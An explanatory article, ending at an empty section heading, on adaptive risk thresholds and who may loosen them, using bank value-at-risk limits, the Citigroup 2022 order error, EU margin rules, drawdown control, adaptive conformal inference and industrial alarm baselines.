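# Adaptive risk thresholds in automated systems and who may change them

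## What a risk threshold is and how it can change

A risk threshold, or limit, is a level of measured risk above which a predetermined response is required. Banks set limits on how much a trading desk stands to lose in a day, and safety regulators set limits on the chance of a fatal accident. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists several from safety regulation. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year. AI developers have begun to set thresholds too, mostly for their models' dangerous capabilities.

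A formula recalculates an adaptive limit as data arrive, while other limits stay the same until a manager or committee changes them. A change loosens a limit if it permits more risk and tightens it if it permits less. Loosening can be sensible, but it is also the easiest way to eliminate a breach, which occurs when measured risk exceeds the limit. The risk taker (the person, desk or system whose actions the limit constrains) usually has the most to gain from loosening, so it matters who may do it.

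### The parts of a threshold

Suppose a bank limits a trading desk's one-day value at risk (VaR) to $10 million. VaR is the loss that a model estimates the desk has only a small, stated probability of exceeding within a day. If that probability is 5%, a desk exactly at its limit should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in twenty. VaR does not show how much more the desk could lose on those days.

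A common way to calculate VaR is historical simulation. The bank takes the desk's current positions and calculates what they would have gained or lost on each trading day of the past year, given that day's price moves. This gives about 250 hypothetical results. VaR at the 95% level is roughly the thirteenth-worst, since 5% of 250 is 12.5. The period of past data used is called the look-back window. JPMorganChase's *Management’s discussion and analysis* for 2025 describes a model of this type, with a one-day horizon, 12 months of data and a tail-loss calculation that approximates the 95% level.

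The number $10 million is thus one part of a larger arrangement, and somebody has authority over each of the other parts as well. At the invented desk it might look like this:

| Part | At the desk | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Potential trading loss over one day | The board's risk committee |
| Model | Historical simulation, 12 months of data, 95% level | A model-approval team |
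| Limit | $10 million | The independent risk function |
| Response to a breach | Cut positions the same day | The head of trading, with a risk manager's consent |

The independent risk function consists of staff who approve and monitor limits and do not answer to the risk taker.

US law contains a real threshold with the same parts, in a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule for investment funds that use derivatives. The law firm Willkie's *The SEC Adopts Derivatives Rule* (2021) explains that a fund must ensure each business day that its portfolio's VaR does not exceed 200% of the VaR of a "designated reference portfolio". The required response to a breach is fairly mild. According to the legal news site JD Supra, once a fund has been out of compliance for more than five business days, its derivatives risk manager must analyse why and report in writing to the board.

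Banks use similar arrangements for lending. *Managing Risk in Cards Portfolios* (Eder, Labonne and colleagues, 2024) studied the internal limits that four large US banks set on their credit-card business from 2014 to 2021. Each bank tracked between 40 and 150 measures, such as the share of borrowers with poor credit. Some banks set two thresholds for a measure. Crossing the amber threshold required closer monitoring, and crossing the higher red threshold required action. After a breach, the monthly report had to include an explanation and a remediation plan, which risk staff then had to validate. The business line could not change a threshold on its own.

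### Three ways to end a breach without selling anything

One morning, the hypothetical desk's measured VaR is $12 million, above its limit of $10 million. The intended remedy is to sell or hedge until VaR falls to $10 million or below, but the bank has three other ways to end the breach.

It can raise the limit to $13 million. It can adopt a different model, under which the same positions have a VaR of $9 million. Or it can grant a waiver, which leaves the limit and the breach in place but allows the desk to proceed. In all three cases the desk holds the same positions as before and would lose just as much on a bad day.

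Raising the limit is the most visible of these because it changes the number in the bank's policy. Goldman Sachs openly raised its firm-wide limit temporarily after exceeding its internal VaR limit 16 times in six months of turbulent markets, according to Risk.net's *Goldman breached VAR limit 16 times in H1*.

A change of model is much harder to spot, because the policy still contains a limit of $10 million and the daily report now shows the desk comfortably inside it. A lower figure doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide anything, since banks revise their models regularly, often for good reasons. In April 2025 JPMorganChase refined the data behind one of its VaR models to reflect certain loan positions more appropriately. Had the refined data been in use for the whole of 2025, the bank's reported average VaR of $40 million would have been only $1 million lower. The invented desk's new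 model cuts the reported figure by a quarter during a breach. A new VaR model at JPMorgan also lowered the figure during a breach in early 2012. One of the arguments Koessler and colleagues list against risk thresholds for AI is that a threshold may create an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates.

Measured risk can fall even when nobody changes the model or the positions. Part of the decline in JPMorganChase's average value at risk between 2024 and 2025 came from old market volatility dropping out of the one-year look-back window. When measured risk falls this way, a desk with a fixed dollar limit has room to take more risk.

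A single waiver may do little harm. But if the desk gets one every time its VaR falls between $10 million and $13 million, its limit is in practice $13 million.

Suppose the bank's only rule on the subject is that nobody may raise a desk's limit without the consent of the independent risk function. The rule stops the increase to $13 million. It doesn't cover the model that gives $9 million or the waiver, because neither changes the limit. If the head of trading can choose the model or sign the waiver, the desk can take the same risk as before without the bank breaking its rule.

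Actual rules usually cover more than that. For trading desks that underwrite securities, the Code of Federal Regulations, in *17 CFR § 255.4* (2023), requires written procedures for reviewing and approving any trade that would exceed a desk's limit. It also requires an analysis of the basis for any temporary or permanent increase in the limit, and an independent review. The rule therefore covers waivers as well as higher limits. A new model is neither an increase in the limit nor a trade over it, so a bank needs a separate process for approving one. JPMorganChase describes its model reviews and approvals under model risk management, separately from its account of VaR. This arrangement is reasonable if the people reviewing a new model know that a desk is in breach and that the new model would end the breach.

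### Changes by formula and changes by decision

Eder and colleagues sort the threshold changes they observed into ad hoc management decisions and automatic changes, which occurred because a rule with time-varying parameters defined the threshold. Only a few of the card thresholds were automatic, but formulas are a natural choice in trading and industrial systems, where conditions can change faster than a committee can meet.

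With a formula, it is less obvious who has loosened a limit. Suppose the bank sets the invented desk's limit at 1.25 times the desk's average VaR over the previous 60 trading days. VaR has been steady at $8 million, so the limit is $10 million. VaR then jumps to $12 million and stays there. Each day a reading of 8 leaves the window and a reading of 12 enters it, so that after *n* days the limit, in millions of dollars, is

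1.25 × (8 + 4*n*/60) = 10 + *n*/12.

After 24 trading days the limit reaches $12 million and the breach ends, although nobody has sold anything or approved a higher limit. With a window of 20 days instead of 60, this would have taken 8 days. With a multiplier of 1.5, the limit would have started at $12 million and there would have been no breach.

So someone did make a decision when they chose the multiplier and the window, perhaps years before the breach. Requiring approval for every new value of the limit would defeat the purpose of the formula. The right to set the parameters needs guarding instead, because a trader who can shorten the window has as much power over the limit as one who can type in a new number.

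The SEC's derivatives rule divides control over a fund's value-at-risk (VaR) limit. The SEC set the limit at 200% of a reference portfolio's VaR, and the fund's derivatives risk manager chooses that portfolio. If the portfolio's VaR rises from $5 million to $6 million, the fund's limit rises from $10 million to $12 million without anyone making a new decision. Choosing a more volatile reference portfolio would also raise the limit, so that choice deserves scrutiny.

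### Hard and soft limits

Limits also differ in what happens when someone reaches them. A hard limit blocks the action, while a soft limit gives a warning and leaves the decision to a person. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, makes the same distinction in its consultation draft *Unauthorised trading frameworks* (2025) and says a soft block is not a control. It adds that more senior managers can sometimes release a hard block, so a hard limit can be waived too. Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, reviewed banks' trading controls and considered hard blocks more effective than soft ones (*Good practices on managing operational risk associated with trading activities*, 2026).

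An accident at Citigroup's London broker shows why. On 2 May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, creating an order for $444 billion. British financial regulators later fined the firm and reconstructed what happened. The order system produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up box that showed only 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 came from hard blocks, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The trader overrode all the soft warnings with a click. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order, and $196 billion went on towards the market, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). Further controls held up most of the rest. By the time the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The error cost the firm $48 million.

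One of the soft limits in that system capped the value of a whole basket of shares at $100 million. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on basket value, and the FCA concluded that a similar one in London would have prevented the incident. A hard limit doesn't help if it is set too high, though. London had a hard limit of $2 billion on the value of each stock in a basket, which the firm cut to $250 million afterwards.

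Usage of terms like "hard" varies. In the study by Eder and colleagues, the card lenders' "hard" red threshold requires managers to act but doesn't block anything by itself.

### Breaches, losses and loosenings

A breach, a loss and a loosening can each happen without the other two. If the hypothetical desk has a VaR of $12 million against its $10 million limit and makes money that day, it has breached the limit without a loss. If its VaR is $9 million and it loses $11 million, it has a loss without a breach. If the bank raises the limit to $13 million at an annual review, while VaR is $7 million and the desk is in profit, it has loosened the limit without a breach or a loss.

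Real banks show the same pattern. *Goldman breached VAR limit 16 times in H1* notes that in the half-year in which Goldman Sachs passed its VaR limit 16 times, it also had 40 days with trading profits above $100 million. JPMorganChase counted 12 days out of 259 in 2025 on which its loss exceeded its VaR. That is close to the 13 or so days expected from a sound model at a rate of one day in twenty, and it does not show whether any desk had passed a limit.

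Financial journalism blurs the distinction. Risk.net's *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs* uses "breach" for two days when losses exceeded the VaR that the bank calculates for its regulators. Bankers call such a day a backtesting exception. An exception can raise the capital a bank must hold, as it did in that case, but it need not involve a limit on anyone's trading.

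### When loosening is right

Some loosening should be allowed, because the people who set a limit can get it wrong. They may have set it too low at the start, the business may have grown, or the model may overstate the risk. In such a case, holding the invented desk to $10 million forces it to sell good positions, possibly at bad prices. Eder and colleagues quote a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US banking supervisor, that describes limits as "tools that management can adjust when conditions or risk appetites change". The card lenders used them that way, raising about 3.3% of their thresholds and lowering about 2.9% in an average month before April 2020.

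Limits can also be too loose. After the market turmoil of the late 1990s, the OCC's *Bulletin 1999-2* (1999) reported that, once losses occurred, some bank boards had less tolerance for loss than the VaR limits they had approved implied. A board's approval of a limit is therefore weak evidence that the limit is right.

Citigroup's accident involved a debatable loosening of a risk threshold. One control in its trading system suspended orders in a stock once the price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, the desk that handled electronic orders raised the percentage from 5% to 15%. This change is easy to defend, since a 5% threshold would presumably have suspended a great many ordinary orders that month. But the threshold stayed at 15% after the markets calmed down. According to the FCA, nobody reviewed it until after the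 error of May 2022, when the firm restored it to 5% within days. A 5% threshold would have suspended more of the mistaken orders, although the FCA does not say how many.

A defensible loosening can thus become a bad one through neglect, and a desk that has breached its limit can nearly always offer a respectable reason for a higher limit or a new model. Extra approvals and delays would catch some of the bad changes but also hold up good ones. The remaining questions are when limits loosen for bad reasons, and which procedures prevent that without holding up too many good changes.

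## Why automated systems adjust their own limits

The usual argument for letting a formula adjust a limit based on data is that a fixed limit produces too many false alarms or misses real danger when conditions change, and people react too slowly to keep adjusting it by hand. However, making a limit impossible to change would prevent anyone from loosening it for a bad reason.

### Do the premises hold?

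Measured risk changes as conditions change, even when the risk taker does nothing. *A comparative analysis of tools to limit the procyclicality of initial margin*, a Bank of England paper, tracks a VaR calculation over four years for an unchanged portfolio, using a 500-day look-back window. The highest figure was about 2.3 times the lowest. A desk holding that portfolio could have breached a fixed VaR limit, and come back under it, without trading.

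A fixed limit may give false alarms or miss unusual readings when operating conditions change. Suppose an engineer sets an alarm two standard deviations above a sensor's average reading. If the readings follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them set off the alarm. The plant then switches to a different raw material, and the readings spread out twice as far around the same average. The alarm level is now one standard deviation above the average, and about 16% of readings set it off. If the spread halves instead, the level is four standard deviations above the average, and about one reading in 30,000 reaches it. The alarm would then miss some readings that are very unusual for the new material.

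The extra alarms in this example are false only if the wider spread is harmless. When a desk's VaR doubles because markets have become more dangerous, the resulting breaches are correct, since the desk stands to lose more. By contrast, the large price moves of March 2020 did not by themselves make a given order more likely to be a typing error, so a higher price threshold at Citigroup made sense for a while. A formula that uses only the readings cannot distinguish these two cases.

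The evidence that people react too slowly is mixed. Citigroup's desk raised its threshold during the turmoil but took more than two years to lower it again. Formulas can also be slow. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, compared two measures of risk at eight large US banks during the financial crisis. The volatility implied by the prices of options on the banks' shares, which reflects what traders expect, spiked in December 2008. The banks' own VaR per dollar of assets peaked about six months later, in June 2009, because the banks calculated it from a window of past data. A person can't reset a limit between the actions of a system that trades many times a second, but that matters only if the right limit changes that fast.

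Even if all the premises hold, the system need not derive its limit from the data. Industrial plants can use state-based alarms, for which engineers set a limit for each operating state in advance and the control system switches between them. For example, low flow through a pump is a warning sign while the pump is running but normal once an operator has switched it off, so a single limit would set off the alarm at every stop. With state-based limits, the low-flow alarm applies only in the running state, perhaps with a lower limit for the first minute after start-up. The limit changes with conditions, but only to values that engineers have approved. The weak point is the rule that decides which state the plant is in. If the pump fails and the system classifies it as switched off, the alarm will not warn the operators.

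The argument also doesn't establish what a formula should hold steady. The invented desk's limit was 1.25 times its average VaR, so it rose as VaR rose. This keeps breaches rare whatever happens to the risk, but it loosens the limit in a crisis. A formula that follows the data can instead hold the risk itself steady, by permitting smaller positions as markets become more dangerous.

### Position limits and value at risk

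Adrian and Shin describe a rule that holds risk steady. A bank keeps its capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses) equal to its VaR. If *E* is the capital and *v* is the VaR per dollar of assets, the rule permits assets of

*A* = *E* / *v*.

With capital of 100 and a VaR of 5% of assets, the bank may hold up to 2,000 in assets. If VaR doubles to 10%, the bank may hold only 1,000, so it must sell half its assets or double its capital.

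Volatility often rises while prices are falling, which makes the sale bigger. If the assets lose 1% of their value as VaR doubles, they are worth 1,980 and the bank's capital falls to 80. The rule now permits assets of only 800, so the bank has to sell 1,180, or about 60% of what it holds.

In calm markets the rule instead lets the bank expand. If VaR falls to 4%, the bank with capital of 100 may hold assets of 2,500, so it can borrow to buy another 500. Economists call such a limit procyclical because it is loose in calm markets, when banks already want to expand, and forces them to sell under stress.

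Selling may well be prudent for a single bank, but when many banks apply the same rule to the same market history, they all try to sell at once and prices fall further. Lower prices reduce their capital and raise measured volatility, so the rule then requires more sales. The limits make the crisis worse even though no bank has loosened a limit or ignored a breach.

Adrian and Shin studied eight large US banks, including Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers and JPMorgan Chase, and found that they behaved much as the rule predicts. In the crisis, VaR per dollar of assets rose by more than five standard deviations, measured against its variation before 2007. Leverage, which is assets divided by capital, fell by more than five standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008. The ratio of VaR to capital barely moved. US securities firms in general also tended to adjust by borrowing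 and repaying debt. From 1990 to 2012, quarterly changes in their debt matched changes in their assets almost dollar for dollar, while their capital hardly responded.

In the statistical analysis, the five investment banks among the eight follow the rule less closely. Under the rule, leverage equals 1/*v*, so leverage should fall by about 1% when *v* rises by 1%. Adrian and Shin estimated a fall of between 0.38% and 0.48%. Taken at face value, leverage fell by about a quarter when VaR per dollar doubled. The bank in the example would then still hold assets of about 1,500, with a VaR of 150 against capital of 100. In the crisis quarters alone, however, when following the rule was likely to do the most damage, the weighted averages across banks came close to the one-for-one relation.

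None of this proves that the banks' own limits forced the sales. Adrian and Shin worked from published VaR figures and balance sheets. In the theoretical model they offer as one possible explanation, creditors cap the bank's leverage to stop it from gambling with their money. A bank whose lenders withdraw has to sell assets even if its internal limits would let it keep them.

Theory does not settle how much harm such a rule does, either. Adrian and Shin point out that in a common type of economic model, investors increase their leverage in a slump because risky assets then offer high expected returns. A VaR rule would stop those investors from buying when the market most needs buyers. However, in the model in *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, a VaR constraint amplifies shocks to the economy but can sometimes dampen the effect of changing default rates on banks'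 balance sheets.

### How the EU slows down its margin formulas

Clearing houses face the same problem, and EU law addresses it in detail. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a derivative and would bear the loss if either failed to pay, so it collects collateral, called margin, from both. EU law requires the margin to cover losses from at least 99% of the movements in the clearing house's exposures over a suitable period. When markets become more volatile, the margin required under the formula rises. A trading firm with a fixed amount of cash then has to find more cash or close positions, like the bank with a fixed amount of capital.

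Article 28 of the EU's technical standards for clearing houses, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 28 Procyclicality* (2013), requires them to use at least one of three tools:

- a buffer of at least 25% on top of the calculated margin, which the clearing house may temporarily use up when calculated margins are rising significantly;
- a weight of at least 25% on observations from stressed periods;
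- a floor, so that margins never fall below the level calculated with volatility from the past ten years.

Suppose the margin calculated from recent data doubles from 100 to 200, while stressed data alone would give 300 and ten years of data would give 140. A clearing house could apply the stressed weight by adding 75% of the recent figure to 25% of the stressed one.

| Tool | Margin before | Margin after | Increase |
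|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| 25% buffer, fully used up | 125 | 200 | 60% |
| 25% weight on stressed data | 150 | 225 | 50% |
| Ten-year floor | 140 | 200 | 43% |

The table doesn't show which tool is best, because the order would change with other numbers. Each tool reduces the increase by raising margin in calm times, when members would rather use the money elsewhere. Using up the buffer also loosens the requirement in the middle of a crisis, but margin does not drop below the calculated figure.

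A 25% buffer offers limited protection in a severe crisis. If the calculated margin rises from 100 to 230, the buffer reduces the increase from 130% to 84%. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which helps to supervise clearing houses, has acknowledged that margins can rise by more than the buffer, according to the trade publication PostTrade 360. The choice of tools also allowed very different results. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA consults on CCP anti-procyclicality measures* reports that some EU clearing houses' models reacted more procyclically than others under the same rules during the market stress at the start of the Covid pandemic.

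ESMA's *Review of RTS No 153/2013 with respect to procyclicality of CCP margin* (2023) proposed changes to the tools clearing houses use to limit procyclicality in their margin requirements. One aim, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on the review of the RTS* (2023), was to make clearing houses' procedures for choosing, assessing and reviewing these tools more uniform. In November 2025, Better Regulation's copy of Article 28 of the RTS still had the 2013 wording, with a note that it reflected all known changes.

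Parliament and governments changed the parent law, EMIR. The older text required clearing houses to "regularly monitor and, if necessary, revise" their margins. The amended text on EUR-Lex requires them to monitor and revise margins continuously, while taking account of any procyclical effects. The law therefore requires both a more adaptive limit and more care about the harm that adaptation can do. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EMIR 3.0 comes into force on 24 December 2024*, clearing houses must also explain their margin models and make margin calls more predictable. This should help firms work out in advance how much margin they will owe in a crisis and set money aside for it.

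The amended law also bears on the claim that people are too slow, because it makes much of the difference in speed deliberate. A clearing house that wants to make a significant change to its margin model needs approval from both its national supervisor and ESMA. The supervisors have two working days to acknowledge the application, ten to check the documents, forty to assess the risk, fifteen for a joint opinion and ten for a decision. Even if no document is missing, that is 77 working days, or about three and a half months, which is too slow for responding to a market crisis. But the supervisors can allow a provisional change sooner, and a clearing house needs no new approval for a parameter value that results from applying an approved method. Lawmakers gave supervisors time to examine the method so that the clearing house could then apply it without asking again.

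### Limits that follow the risk taker's own results

A limit can follow the portfolio's own gains and losses as well as market data, as it does in drawdown control. Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, studied an investor who never wants to lose more than a fixed percentage of the highest wealth reached so far. A fund manager might have this aim because clients tend to leave after a large fall.

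If *W* is current wealth, *M* is the past peak and *α* is the fraction of the peak to protect, the floor is *αM*. For a standard class of preferences, Grossman and Zhou showed that the best policy is to hold risky assets in proportion to the surplus over the floor:

exposure = *m* × (*W* − *αM*).

The multiplier *m* sets how much exposure the investor takes for each unit of surplus. With a peak of 100, a floor of 90 and a multiplier of 3, the exposure is 30 at a wealth of 100, 15 at 95 and zero at 90. The fall from 100 to 95 doesn't breach the floor, but the formula still tightens the limit, halving the exposure. It would cut exposure after a loss even if market volatility were constant, because the investor has less left to lose before reaching the floor.

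A new peak in wealth raises the floor. If wealth grows from 100 to 101, the floor rises from 90 to 90.9, the surplus from 10 to 10.1 and the exposure from 30 to only 30.3. The floor doesn't change while wealth is below its old peak, so a gain from 95 to 96 raises exposure from 15 to 18. Grossman and Zhou conjectured that if many investors followed such a rule, their reluctance to take more risk at a peak might make it hard for market prices to rise past an all-time high.

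The protection depends on being able to sell in time. With a multiplier of 3, the portfolio hits its floor if the risky assets lose a third of their value before the investor can adjust, since a third of 30 uses up the surplus of 10. With a multiplier of 10, the exposure is 100 and a sudden fall of 10% is enough. *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (2005) also shows that the strategy loses its optimal long-run growth when trades happen at separate moments instead of continuously.

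The rule also limits gains after a run of losses. At a wealth of 91 the exposure is only 3, so if the risky assets gain 10%, the investor earns 0.3. An investor who has stayed within the rule can therefore miss most of a recovery, which gives a manager a strong motive to argue that the old peak is out of date. If the manager may reset the peak to 95 when wealth is 95, the floor drops to 85.5 and the exposure nearly doubles, from 15 to 28.5, with the formula unchanged.

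### Adaptive conformal inference

Some AI systems have an adjustable level of caution in their predictions. A common way to set it is conformal prediction, which turns a model's single best guess into a range. Say a model predicts the temperature in a chemical reactor, and 90% of its past predictions were within 8 degrees of the truth. When it predicts 300 degrees, the range is 292 to 308, and the true temperature should fall outside it about 10% of the time. This works as long as past errors are a fair guide to the next one, which may not be true after a sensor wears or the raw material changes.

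Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed changing the 10% setting after every prediction:

*a*(*t*+1) = *a*(*t*) + *g*(*a* − err).

Here *a* is the share of misses that the designer wants, *a*(*t*) is the setting currently in use and *g* is the step size. The term err is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With *a* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.05, one miss cuts *a*(*t*) from 0.10 to 0.055. The range must now cover 94.5% of past errors instead of 90%, so it widens, perhaps to 10 degrees on either side. Each correct prediction then adds 0.005, and nine in a row bring the setting back to 0.10.

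One miss and nine correct predictions cancel out exactly, and the long-run guarantee rests on this bookkeeping. Adding up the updates over *T* predictions and rearranging gives

share of misses − *a* = (*a*(1) − *a*(*T*+1)) / (*gT*).

The setting stays bounded. If it falls below zero, the range includes every possible value, so the next prediction cannot miss and the setting rises. If it rises above one, the range is empty, so every prediction misses and the setting falls. The numerator of the fraction therefore stays small while the denominator keeps growing, and the share of misses approaches *a* however the data behave.

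This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for a risk limit. In their experiments, Gibbs and Candès started at 0.10 with a step size of 0.005. With those settings, the formula guarantees only that the share of misses after *T* predictions is within 181/*T* of the target. Guaranteeing a share within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 predictions, or about 72 years at one prediction per trading day. This is a worst case, and the method usually does far better. But the guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream of data, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes. The average can therefore be close to the target even if the misses cluster in a crisis.

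A larger step makes the setting respond faster but also fluctuate more. With a step size of 0.05, three misses in a row push the setting from 0.10 to below zero. The system's prediction then includes every possible outcome, so it is always correct but useless. With a step size of 0.005, it takes 23 consecutive misses for the setting to fall below zero. Gibbs and Candès recommend larger steps where conditions shift more, which requires some idea of how much they will shift. They left open the problem of how to choose the step size automatically.

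Their tests give some direct evidence on whether fixed settings fail. In one, they predicted the volatility of individual shares with a standard forecasting model and aimed to cover 90% of outcomes. The version with a fixed setting drifted far from 90% for long periods, and for the mortgage company Fannie Mae it failed during the 2008 crisis. The adaptive version stayed about as close to 90% as chance alone would allow. They chose the four shares in their main comparison from a set of twelve because the fixed version clearly failed on them, so the comparison doesn't show how often fixed settings fail. They report that the adaptive version did well on all twelve.

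The fixed version held only the 10% setting constant. It recalculated its ranges every day from the last 1,250 trading days, but this rolling window still adapted too slowly, much like the banks' VaR in 2008 and 2009.

In their other test, Gibbs and Candès predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election. They fed in about 3,000 counties by time zone, from east to west, to imitate the order in which results arrive. The fixed version's coverage dropped sharply each time the data moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive version's stayed near 90%.

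The quality of the measurement also matters. When Gibbs and Candès stopped scaling the forecast errors by the predicted volatility, the adaptive version's coverage also swung widely. The method also requires the true outcome after every prediction, which is easy to get for share prices but much harder for an AI agent whose mistakes come to light weeks later. Gibbs and Candès say their method does not handle delayed outcomes.

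A wider range did not constrain anyone in these tests, but in a control system it could make the system more or less cautious, depending on how the system uses the range. For example, a delivery robot that must keep out of every place where a pedestrian might be would have less room to move when the range widens, so a miss would make it more careful. An alarm that sounds whenever a reading falls outside the predicted range would become less sensitive. Every alarm counts as a miss and widens the range, so the next reading has to be further from the prediction to set it off. If the readings drift slowly towards a real fault, the alarm can settle back to sounding for about one reading in ten while the fault gets worse.

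## How a formula can loosen a limit after a loss

Many adaptive limits depend on an estimate of how much results normally vary, and a large loss raises that estimate. Whether the limit then tightens or loosens depends on where the estimate enters the formula. An ordinary statistical alarm loosens after a loss, while drawdown control tightens. Adaptive conformal inference also tightens when a wider prediction range makes the system more careful.

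### One estimate in two formulas

A trading system's last twenty daily results alternate between +1 and −1. Their mean *m* is 0 and their standard deviation *s*, which measures their spread, is 1. An alarm sounds when a result is more than three standard deviations below the mean:

alarm level = *m* − 3*s* = 0 − 3 × 1 = −3.

The system then loses 10, and the alarm sounds as it should. By the next day, that loss has replaced a +1 in the twenty-day window. The mean is now −0.55 and the standard deviation about 2.38, so the alarm level is about −7.7. A loss of 7 would have set off the alarm a day earlier but no longer does.

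If the system does lose 7, that loss also enters the window and moves the alarm level to about −9.1. A loss of 9 then doesn't set off the alarm, and it moves the level to about −11. Another loss of 10 would then no longer set off the alarm, only three days after the first one did.

The system might use the same estimate to set the size of its position:

position = 100 / *s*,

where *s* comes from the results that a constant position of 100 would have produced. After the loss of 10, the position falls from 100 to about 42. The alarm formula multiplies by *s* and the position formula divides by it, so one loss loosens the alarm and tightens the position limit. A firm that uses both formulas gets a smaller position and a less sensitive alarm.

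A short window can disable the alarm if it includes the result being tested. An extreme number raises the standard deviation, so in any set of ten numbers, none can be more than three standard deviations from the mean. With a ten-day window that includes today, no loss today could set off this alarm.

Factories have the same problem with control charts, which show whether a process has moved outside its usual limits. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) explains that outliers in the data used to set those limits widen them and make later faults harder to spot.

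### When a crisis leaves the look-back window

If the market returns to its old pattern, the loss of 10 drops out of the window after twenty trading days. The alarm level then returns to −3 and the position to 100. The position formula also loosens, but later, on an ordinary trading day.

Historical simulation, in which VaR is roughly the thirteenth-worst of 250 daily results, can produce a larger jump. Suppose the window contains 15 crisis days on which the desk's current positions would have lost more than $20 million, and their largest loss on any other day would have been $9 million. VaR is then above $20 million, and a desk with a $10 million limit has to sell more than half its positions.

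About a year after the crisis began, the crisis days start to drop out of the window. Once three have dropped out, 12 remain, and the thirteenth-worst result is a $9 million loss from an ordinary day. The desk may now buy back everything it sold, although nobody has changed its $10 million limit or the model.

Similarly, JPMorgan's average VaR fell from $106 million in the first quarter of 2021 to $43 million in the second. In its quarterly filing, JPMorgan Chase (2021) attributed the fall to volatility from the start of the pandemic dropping out of the one-year window. The first-quarter average also included a large shareholding that the bank no longer held by the end of March, so the window may not explain the whole fall. The figures don't show whether any desk used the extra room under its limit.

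JPMorgan had eight backtesting exceptions (losses beyond its regulatory VaR) in the last quarter of 2021, the most since public disclosures began in 2015, according to Risk.net's *JP Morgan incurs eight VAR breaches, triggering capital hike*. Exceptions are more likely when VaR is calculated without the pandemic's worst days. But other banks also had more exceptions that quarter, as volatile markets caused unexpectedly large losses, according to *Top US banks record 14 VAR breaches*, so the timing alone doesn't show that leaving out those days caused JPMorgan's exceptions.

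A bank can avoid the sudden jump by giving older days gradually less weight. If the weights shrink by 1% a day, a crisis loses half its weight in about 69 trading days. The limit still loosens when nothing is happening, and it starts loosening sooner.

### Repeated drawdown resets

A 10% drawdown stop closes a fund's positions once the fund has fallen 10% from its peak. The fund now stands at 90 and can't trade again while the old peak of 100 counts, because it is still at the stop. A simple way to restart is to treat 90 as the new peak. The next stop is then at 81 and the one after that at 72.9:

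100 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9.

The fund has lost 27.1% under a 10% stop. Each stop worked as designed, but the resets loosened the limit. After seven rounds, the fund would have lost more than half its value.

A daily loss limit works like a drawdown stop that resets every night. A fund with a 2% daily limit can lose 33% over twenty trading days without exceeding it. A user of QuantConnect, a platform for building automated trading strategies, describes a nightly reset in the forum thread *risk management doesn't seem to be limiting drawdown to specified max percentage*. The user's code blocks a strategy from re-entering a trade after a drawdown stop, then lifts the block at 23:59 each day. This one example doesn't show how common such resets are.

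### Baselines that absorb a fault

Many industrial alarms compare new readings with a baseline, a statistical description of normal operation. If engineers recalculate it from recent data, slow deterioration becomes part of the baseline.

Suppose a motor bearing normally runs at 60 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees in its daily readings. A fixed alarm set three standard deviations above the average sounds at 66 degrees. As the bearing begins to wear, its temperature rises by 0.1 degrees a day. After 60 days its typical temperature is 66 degrees, so the fixed alarm sounds about every other day.

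An alarm based on the last 60 readings has moved up too. The average of those readings is about 3 degrees below the current typical temperature, and the upward trend has widened their spread to a standard deviation of about 2.65. The alarm level is therefore 3 × 2.65 − 3, or about 5 degrees, above the current typical temperature, and it stays that far above as the bearing heats up. The alarm sounds on roughly one day in 140. After a year the bearing is running at more than 96 degrees, and the alarm sounds no more often than after two months.

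A long attack can have the same effect on a baseline. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, tested attack detectors on recordings from a water-treatment testbed, including one ten-hour attack. For each detector, they compared a fixed threshold, a threshold recalculated from the previous 12 hours, and a version that updated both the threshold and the baseline. The table shows three of the five detectors. The first figure is the share of attack time flagged, and the second is the share of normal time flagged by mistake.

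| Detector | Both fixed | Threshold updated | Both updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 68.8% / 1.3% | 16.2% / 0.7% | 5.2% / 1.2% |
| NSIBF | 94.1% / 80.3% | 71.1% / 3.3% | 40.2% / 4.7% |
| FuSAGNet | 94.6% / 79.2% | 19.5% / 2.0% | 71.2% / 1.4% |

GeCo worked well with everything fixed, but updating made it almost useless. NSIBF and FuSAGNet were useless with everything fixed because they raised false alarms during about 80% of normal operating time. NSIBF did best when only its threshold changed, while FuSAGNet also needed a new baseline.

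The version that updated the baseline had a safeguard that paused those updates while alarms were frequent. The safeguard helped FuSAGNet a great deal but did not help GeCo. The threshold kept adapting during a pause. Each pause had a maximum length; without one, a lasting change in the plant could have stopped the baseline updates for good.

Across five detectors and three testbeds, Shi and colleagues got the best average results by updating the baseline only where the scores suggested it was out of date. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this averaged 0.809, against 0.751 for never updating and 0.759 for always updating. However, they chose which baselines to update after looking at the whole recording, which a plant operator can't do during an attack.

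### What the remedies cost

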